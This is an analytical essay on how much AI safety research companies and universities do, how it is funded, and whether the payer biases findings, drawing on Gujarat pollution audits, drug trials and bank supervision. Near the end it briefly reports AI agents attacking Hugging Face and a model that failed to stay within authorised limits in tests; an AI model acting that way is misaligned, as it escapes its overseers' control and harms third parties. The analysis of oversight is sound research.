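*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition of safety that included policy research, bias, and the reliability of products already on the market. It compared research from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team searched a research database for terms such as "language model", added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used an OpenAI model to help decide which papers concerned safety and reliability.

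"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" counts 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI. The companies it covers contributed 383 of the 1,178, nearly five times as many as Delaney and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from including two more companies and a longer period, but the count clearly also depends a great deal on the definition of safety research.

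The total of 9,439 may count the safety papers twice. The table behind it lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers under "all generative AI", which makes 8,261, and the sum reaches 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added. Safety's share is about 12% if 9,439 is right and about 14% if the 8,261 papers already include the safety work. To compare the two groups, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half of it. On this basis, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

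This result is weaker evidence than it seems against critics who say that companies neglect safety, because a company can raise its safety share without doing any more safety research if it keeps other discoveries secret, such as methods for building stronger models. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may have held research back for competitive reasons. The shares also cover only generative AI at eleven institutions, so they provide little evidence about AI research as a whole.

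Strauss and colleagues mainly object to the kind of safety research that companies do. Company papers increasingly dealt with aligning and testing models before release, while interest in problems such as bias faded. They say only universities still study ethics and bias in generative AI. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risks or settings, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. None of the papers on how models influence behaviour looked at addiction or at people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

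Some of these numbers fit the spillover prediction well. Universities published about 2.3 generative AI papers for every company paper. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the counts were nearly equal, with 28 university papers and 24 company papers. On misinformation, universities published 53 papers and companies published 8. Customers complain when a model invents facts or writes broken code, whereas the victims of misinformation are often people who never bought the product. Medicine fits the prediction less well, because universities published 53 papers and companies only 9, even though hospitals are potential customers. Only five papers covered copyright, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

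Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the lack of research on deployed systems. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation because, in their own data, university researchers, who have no products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas. Strauss and colleagues also estimate that just 15–35% of papers on testing and evaluation deal substantively with what happens after release, and they found roughly the same share at companies and universities.

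Access to data also explains part of the pattern. Companies have logs of how people use their models and records of what goes wrong, while outsiders mostly study public incidents and old collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues make this point and propose giving vetted researchers limited access to company records, with legal protection for both sides. If they are right, new grants for universities would do little for research on deployed systems unless companies also opened their records.

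### What a paper count leaves out

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A paper on how a model resists attacks may help attackers get round its defences, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that their count of ten robustness papers understates the work in that area. Some safety methods also make models more capable, and publishing those would help competitors. Other results stay private because researchers don't want to spend a month writing them up. These reasons affect some topics more than others, so adding a fixed percentage can't correct the totals.

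Unpublished tests cause the same difficulty. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by the day of launch. The review shows how little Chinese developers disclose, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust their models. It doesn't show how much testing they do, because they may have tested many of the other models privately, and it gives no comparable figure for American companies.

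Paper counts also ignore quality. A short note on one model counts as much as a method that the whole industry adopts. Citations are one way to adjust for this, and the companies do much better on that measure. In Strauss and colleagues' sample of generative AI research, the companies had fewer than half as many papers as the universities but about 120,000 citations to the universities' 79,000. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

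This supports the defenders' claim that much of the influential research happens inside companies. But citations measure use, and researchers may cite a company's paper because they have to work with its model. A few papers can also dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues' citation data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. That training also made the product better, so it is debatable whether the paper should count as safety work.

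### China's growing literature

Counts for China show that safety research can grow quickly outside the leading companies. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the safety organisation Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. The 2025 edition reported that the monthly average had risen from 11 papers to 26 within a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

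Concordia AI released its next edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives that edition's count as 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. These figures are for single months, and April may have been unusually busy, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages. Still, the rise is large enough that the upward trend is hardly in doubt.

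Universities host 20 of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote roughly one paper in ten. Independent organisations are much weaker, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety research in China has almost no money, partly because the law restricts foreign funding and steers charities towards state-approved causes. Even China's counterpart to other countries' government AI institutes began without its own budget or staff, as a network of people already employed at other bodies.

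A country can therefore produce many more safety papers while almost nobody outside the state, the universities and the companies gets paid to write them. ChinaTalk considers this a disadvantage because independent groups in the West can spend years on an idea before a government or a company considers it important, while a researcher in a state institute needs official interest first. EconoTimes cautions that nobody has measured how much money reaches independent researchers in China.

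### How many people

The available headcounts are old and largely guesswork. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, puts the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI at 5 to 20 people each and Anthropic's at 10 to 40. The total of 20 to 80 people was 0.6% to 2.5% of the three companies' combined staff, which was then about 3,150 on McAleese's figures. He counted only research aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, not work on fairness, privacy or disinformation. The teams would have been larger by Strauss and colleagues' definition.

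Counts of people outside the companies are no more reliable. More than 200 researchers had listed "AI safety" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles, but many of them worked at companies, and many other safety researchers don't list it. Any total would also change noticeably if the definition were widened to include one more organisation the size of METR.

A company publishing a safety headcount for 2026 would have to decide whether to count an engineer who keeps the monitoring system running, or someone who splits their time between training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better spreadsheets. It could double its reported safety staff by counting such people. An outsider would learn more from a list of jobs, with the share of time each person spends on safety, than from a single number.

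### How much money

McAleese cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. By 2023, Open Philanthropy, then probably the largest funder, was spending about $46 million a year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. McAleese estimated that four companies with safety teams, including the much smaller Conjecture, contributed $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). If the $32 million estimate is right, the three philanthropic funds together spent more than twice as much as the companies.

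That ratio probably reflects the method more than the companies. McAleese multiplied the guessed size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other expenses. He based the multiplier on two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Using 3.3 for the companies would raise the estimate from $32 million to about $53 million. He thought his own figure was probably too low, because companies like OpenAI can afford far more computing power than nonprofits.

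More recently, one writer's estimate in ChinaTalk put Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, at least three times what the big funders in McAleese's overview gave in 2023. ChinaTalk expects giving to pass $1 billion by next year as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of the new money for outside research could therefore come from people who grew rich from the companies the researchers study. Even $600 million would be about 0.2% of what Jones's estimate implies for the United States each year, though his figure covers spending from every source.

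Yearly government spending is hard to estimate because governments announce programmes that run for several years and cover more than research. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for an AI taskforce whose remit included regulation and international coordination. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the programme to a philanthropic total would count the $5 million twice. McAleese estimates that academic funding contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related research one includes.

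Comparing these sums with the vast amounts that technology companies are spending on data centres in 2026 makes safety spending look misleadingly small. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years and serve customers as well as researchers, including safety teams. A fairer comparison would set a developer's yearly safety spending against its yearly research and development spending, counting computing time in both.

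Including computing time could greatly change estimates of safety spending. Suppose a developer employs 100 safety researchers at a full cost of $600,000 each. The payroll method gives $60 million. If the researchers also use 2% of the computing power in a research budget that includes $10 billion for computing, the total is $260 million, and the payroll method leaves out more than three-quarters of it. The accounts of an outside evaluator that receives free model use will also show less than its work costs.

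Even an honest company would struggle to work out how much of its computing bill went to safety, because there is no natural way to split the cost of a training run that improves both safety and the product. The proposal that developers should spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety has the same problem. A company could reach the target by relabelling work it would have done anyway, unless the rule specified which uses of computing time count and allowed someone outside the company to inspect the usage records.

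## Experiments and comparisons from other industries: does the payer change the findings?

Paper counts and funding totals can't show whether payment changes what researchers find, because companies and universities study different things. A trial with factories in western India offers better evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly pollution audits for plants that could pollute badly. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also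 decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the trial, plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

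The researchers and the regulator tested a new system for two years. They randomly assigned new rules to about half of the 473 plants that qualified for private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900 |
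| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit depending on how well readings match the re-checks |

The researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants under the usual rules, to learn how honest the old system was. Only 56% of the colleges' readings met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that 85% did. The gap was wider for particles in chimney gases, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where a false number was unlikely to attract attention.

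Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance figures fell by 81%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and adjusting for the missing reports reduces the improvement from 23 points to 19.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. For AI, this is a reason to look at an evaluator's incentives even when its staff have a good reputation. Gujarat's auditors often made up numbers, though, so they had far more room to improve than a careful research group would.

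Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre behind the trial, reports a 28% drop in air and water pollutants, but the original article found a clear fall only in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by almost half.

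The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because an honest report exposed mainly the dirtiest plants to severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

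### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. The parts also depend on each other. Auditors paid from a central pool can still win work by being lenient if the plant chooses them. Randomly assigned auditors still have a reason to skip laboratory tests if the fee is too low to cover the tests.

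There is some evidence about the effects of separate parts of the new rules. Pollution readings in audit reports had been falling at plants under these rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but something else could have changed that season. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately when one of their clients there had recently been re-checked, which suggests that the checks mattered too. Extra income alone can't explain the results, because audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money wherever they worked but were more honest only under the new rules.

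Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. This version kept random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academics, but J-PAL notes that plants again pay for their own audits. The regulator evidently thought plants could pay as long as they had no say over the auditor or the price. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers had raised the trial's funding.

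The trial gives good evidence that auditors become more honest when the client loses control over hiring, pay and checking all at once. It is weaker evidence for a pooled fund alone, because a developer that pays through a pool but still picks the evaluator would be making only one of those changes.

### Drug trials

Drug research offers far more cases, but the study design is weaker. Most published trials name their funder, so researchers can compare the results of company-funded trials with those of other trials. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

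Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials favoured a drug, a 27% increase would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-funded trials did. The review doesn't establish how much company trials exaggerate a drug's benefit, because the 19 papers that had looked at this had results too different to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

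Some of the difference may have causes other than bias. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless earlier evidence looks promising, while a public funder might test an old drug on a new disease with lower odds of success. Companies can also afford larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. The trials weren't randomly assigned to funders, so the comparison can't rule out these explanations.

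The written conclusions of company-funded studies were also about 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results, which is harder to explain innocently. Choosing promising drugs to test would improve the results, but it wouldn't make authors describe them less faithfully. This finding comes from only six papers, and the plausible range is 2% to 30%.

Sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. Company-funded trials did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. An earlier review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), also found no sign that company-funded research used poorer methods. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias.

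Sponsors can influence a trial in ways that those checks don't cover. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several that the review team identified, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study and reports the results. For example, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, and doctors might then learn little about which drug to prescribe, even if the trial was well run.

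AI developers can similarly choose which version of a model to test, how long to test it and which older model to compare it with. A reviewer who checks only whether the tests followed the stated procedure would miss the effect of these choices. Medicine also has public registries where researchers describe a trial before running it, so outsiders can notice when results never appear. If sponsorship is still associated with favourable findings in a field with those protections, there is little reason to expect AI evaluation to avoid the problem.

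Careless work also has a different effect in AI safety tests than in drug trials. A badly run trial may miss the benefit a drug company usually wants to detect, but careless testing helps an AI developer, which usually hopes to find no dangerous ability. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack will probably find less than someone who spends a month. The closest medical comparison would be between company and independent findings on drugs' side effects, but the Cochrane review had only four papers on this and was inconclusive about whether the funder mattered.

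### Credit ratings and bank examiners

Finance allows closer comparisons because two examiners can judge the same firm. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two credit-rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more when the issuer-paid one had more business at stake, as the theory of client-paid examiners predicts.

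Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. If this holds for AI, a developer could get more reliable safety findings by separating its in-house researchers from the people responsible for product launches, even if it still paid for all the research.

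Bank examiners are the nearest precedent for evaluators who work inside AI companies. American regulators have long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks year-round, where they can see how a bank makes decisions and ask questions as problems develop. The worry is capture, in which examiners gradually come to share the views of the bankers they are supposed to check.

More attention from supervisors seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention, with similar banks that rank lower because their district has bigger banks. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

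There is also evidence that examiners' loyalties affect their judgement. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners' leniency was associated with more bank failures, and the study linked it to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. It found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there.

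Neither study compares resident examiners with visiting ones, so the evidence on the effect of residence is mostly testimony. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. The staff he interviewed described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim's report makes capture believable, but it can't show whether visiting examiners would have done better, because they might have noticed less even if they deferred less.

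The argument that examiners learn more from inside a company applies fairly well to AI, since a developer's monitoring logs and internal arguments are hard to understand from outside. But bank examiners have protections that don't carry over. They are public employees with a legal right to see a bank's records and a regulator's power behind them, whereas an AI evaluator who depends on an invitation can lose access by being difficult. Banking also offers no model for publication, because regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. A bank examiner can get a finding acted on without publishing it, but publishing may be the only way an evaluator without legal powers can put pressure on a company.

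### Technology companies and research on their products

Technology companies fund much of the university research on technology. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics. It argues that both industries used their funding to look socially responsible, influence universities, shape the questions researchers ask and find useful academic allies.

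The comparison with tobacco shows which methods to watch for, but similar methods don't prove similar effects. Cigarettes kill many people who use them as intended, while AI also has large benefits, and several AI companies openly warn that their products could be dangerous. Much of the money that technology companies give to computer science departments also pays for work unrelated to whether a product is harmful. But AI is harder to study independently in one respect, because scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission but can't study how people use a commercial AI model at scale unless the developer shares its records.

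Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) centre their argument on this control over data in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They make the case for reform with examples, mostly from social media, and do not measure how much funding changes findings. Their most useful idea for AI is "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes.

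Suppose 100 researchers study a possible harm and publish one paper each. Half use a method that detects the harm, and half use one that misses it. A company then funds 30 researchers from the second group, which lets each of them publish three papers instead of one. The share of papers reporting harm falls from 50% to about 31%, although nobody has changed a result or hidden anything. A rule that forbids funders from interfering with research would not prevent this, but having an independent body choose the researchers might.

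Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse researchers of judging harms more strictly than benefits. In one study of Facebook's effect on well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit if its p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump. The p-value was 0.015 but rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the team did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the earlier study's standard. However, the correction is good practice and different studies often use different cut-offs, so this example is better evidence of inconsistency than of a plan to hide harm.

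A second, more serious problem with the election study is that Meta made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content on its platforms while the study was running, and nobody disclosed this when the results were published. The article compares this to putting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone is measuring the smoke. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar problem, because plants knew when they were coming and could run their pollution-control equipment that day. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators a model with stronger safeguards than the one it later sells. Changing who pays would not prevent this, but an evaluator with access to the released model could check for it.

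Evidence on undisclosed funding is suggestive at best. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. The two counts can't be compared directly, because one recipient may publish ten papers and another none, and a fellowship may be unrelated to a later paper. The article reporting these figures also describes authors who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests, which suggests that many researchers don't regard such funding as a conflict.

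Outsiders also depend on companies for usable data. Researchers who joined a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for data, and several papers had appeared before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers could not check the data against another source, so even well-funded independent work could contain errors they would not notice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues still support collaboration with companies because it can provide data that academics could not get otherwise.

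### What AI safety researchers say

In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly wanted to know why so few researchers run studies with human participants, but several interviewees also questioned the neutrality of company research. A policy manager at a nonprofit said companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people trust the results because they assume the companies have the best scientists. Others valued the companies' data and talent. The group was mostly academic, with only one interviewee from industry, and their opinions are evidence that some researchers distrust company research, not that the research is biased.

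The study is more informative about pressures that don't come from companies. One doctoral student described disguising the work they cared about as conventional AI research because their adviser wanted better benchmark scores. Another researcher avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would take her theoretical work less seriously. Money from a public fund would remove the commercial pressure on these departments but not the academic pressure.

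Cost also affects what researchers study. After losing a grant, one interviewee could not run a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Survey respondents named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to human studies, followed by lack of funding. Bo and colleagues note that grant programmes at OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly sought technical proposals. A company and a government can therefore steer researchers towards the same kind of work. A new funder that wants neglected topics studied would have to request proposals on them and cover the cost of the research.

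### Could the Gujarat reform work for AI?

The fixed fee would be the easiest part to copy. The researchers in Gujarat set it at the cost of an audit plus a small margin. A fee for evaluating an AI model would similarly have to cover computing time and weeks of skilled work, or evaluators would have a reason to run fewer tests. Developers would also have to give up the right to negotiate the fee.

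Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms served hundreds of plants and an auditor who upset one plant could expect plenty of other work. If three qualified evaluators served five AI developers, each evaluator would meet the same developers repeatedly, whoever made the assignments, and would still want to stay on good terms with them. Duflo and colleagues also expect longer assignments to work better when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to AI developers, whose internal systems take weeks to understand, but longer assignments bring back the risk of capture. Having few evaluators could help because each has a valuable reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough without oversight, given the recent record of concentrated audit and ratings markets in the United States.

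Re-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI, because AI evaluators lack the settled measurements that the engineering colleges used. Two honest evaluators may disagree because one searched harder. If their pay depended on agreement with the re-check, as it did in Gujarat, an evaluator who found something the checker had missed would lose money.

Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that may suit AI better. The economist David Rahman proposed that whoever employs a monitor could secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. A government institute could ask a developer to train a known flaw into a copy of its model, then give evaluators either that copy or the normal version without telling them which. If the institute also varied who paid the evaluators, it could test experimentally whether the payer affects what they report. This would work only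 for flaws that researchers know how to create, and evaluators might search harder than usual because they knew a flaw could be there. The developer would also have to keep any evaluator working in its own offices from learning which version they had.

Even accurate reports might not change what AI companies do. Gujarat's regulator was already punishing the worst polluters when the trial began, so more accurate readings helped it identify them. Where no regulator can fine a developer or stop a release, a more accurate evaluation can change what the company does only if its managers, its customers or the public act on it.

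## Company documents and employee testimony: safety teams from the inside

Outsiders learn how an AI company treats its safety teams from what the company publishes and from what current and former staff tell reporters, senators and courts. The record is fullest for OpenAI, which made an unusually specific promise about safety research in 2023 and then lost many of the people the promise was meant to benefit.

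### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. As a final check, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught the worst cases. This test resembles the model-organism research that Delaney and colleagues later expected companies to neglect.

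OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise counted only computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the work would get 20 units over four years. If the whole company used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 375 units over the four years. The pledged 20 units would be about 5% of that.

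OpenAI's promise was also vague about timing. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The promise might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. It received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

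These reports are fairly strong evidence that the team was short of computing power. The sources were anonymous, but they had reason to fear losing their jobs or shares, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name. The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people, so its figure isn't necessarily independent confirmation. A share of 1% or 2% in the first year would have been compatible with the pledge if larger shares were to follow in later years, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, long before it could have received them.

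In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Nobody can tell from this account what those ideas would have achieved, so the case is better evidence of how OpenAI treated the team than of how much the shortage reduced safety.

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, though one said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never came back to work after Altman returned. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. A team whose mission OpenAI had called vital therefore relied heavily on one executive's standing with his colleagues.

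### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, and had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities. Goldman (2024) reported that he still ended by telling colleagues he was counting on them to change the culture.

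Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. But they described a different kind of safety work, with much more testing of models under development and less theory about controlling future ones. The two sides disagreed about which research was worth doing as well as how much to spend on it. A manager who sincerely believed in testing current models could still underfund a team that studied future ones.

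In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, several senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what share it was giving to safety. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that OpenAI would keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team.

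The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so giving that team too little would not by itself break the promise. But the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligent systems, and OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI later counted those efforts towards the 20%, the target became much easier to meet. The four years run until July 2027. Records of computing use by project would show whether OpenAI met the original target, only the easier one, or neither.

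### Safety work without a safety team

OpenAI's decision to spread the Superalignment researchers across the company had some defenders. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasted this with keeping the researchers isolated, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit with the people training a model can hear about problems early enough to suggest changes. But they are also harder to count, and no single manager has to explain cuts to their budget.

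OpenAI later made similar changes to its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July 2024, it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 and became an "intern" on a healthcare team after years as a manager. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that OpenAI had announced neither change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while a Safety Advisory Group handled all governance under a leader with a one-year term.

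Rotating the leader makes safety governance less dependent on one person. That dependence was a weakness of the Superalignment team. But a leader with a one-year term has less time to build the kind of influence Sutskever used to defend his budget.

More safety leaders left over the same period. John Schulman, a cofounder who had taken over alignment after Leike, left for Anthropic, a rival, in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November. In September 2026, David Robinson, a prominent member of the Safety Systems team, resigned and published an article in The Atlantic blaming the company's "unimpeded optimism", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

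Such turnover makes long projects harder, but it doesn't measure how much safety work a company does. In June 2026, METR credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of its own agents, though OpenAI had been without a Superalignment team for two years. That monitoring fits the approach Altman and Brockman described in 2024. OpenAI could have more people working on safety than before but fewer working on the problem Leike's team was set up to solve.

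### One pledge withdrawn, several pauses taken

Anthropic has also dropped a prominent promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

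Semafor described the purpose as avoiding slower development. The reasoning resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If Anthropic paused while its rivals were level with it, they could overtake it, and the dangerous technology might arrive almost as soon. On this view, the old pledge would have removed a relatively careful company from the race without making anyone safer.

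But the revised policy requires the least of Anthropic in a close race, which is when the model predicts the greatest danger. It also makes the company's restraint depend on an estimate of its lead, which outsiders have little information to check. The revision is therefore good evidence that competition can lead a company to weaken a voluntary promise, even a company founded by former OpenAI safety staff.

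Later in the year, however, companies paused or delayed some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August 2026. It delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

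Shelving a planned product costs money and may lose customers to a rival, so these decisions count against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop before something goes wrong, because most of the decisions followed a serious incident. The pauses also lasted weeks, whereas the Superalignment project needed years of steady support.

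It is harder to tell how far resources moved permanently. OpenAI said after the attack that it was "investing significantly more" in ways to step in quickly when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That phrase gives neither an amount nor a starting point. The 20% pledge was ambiguous but specific enough for senators to ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

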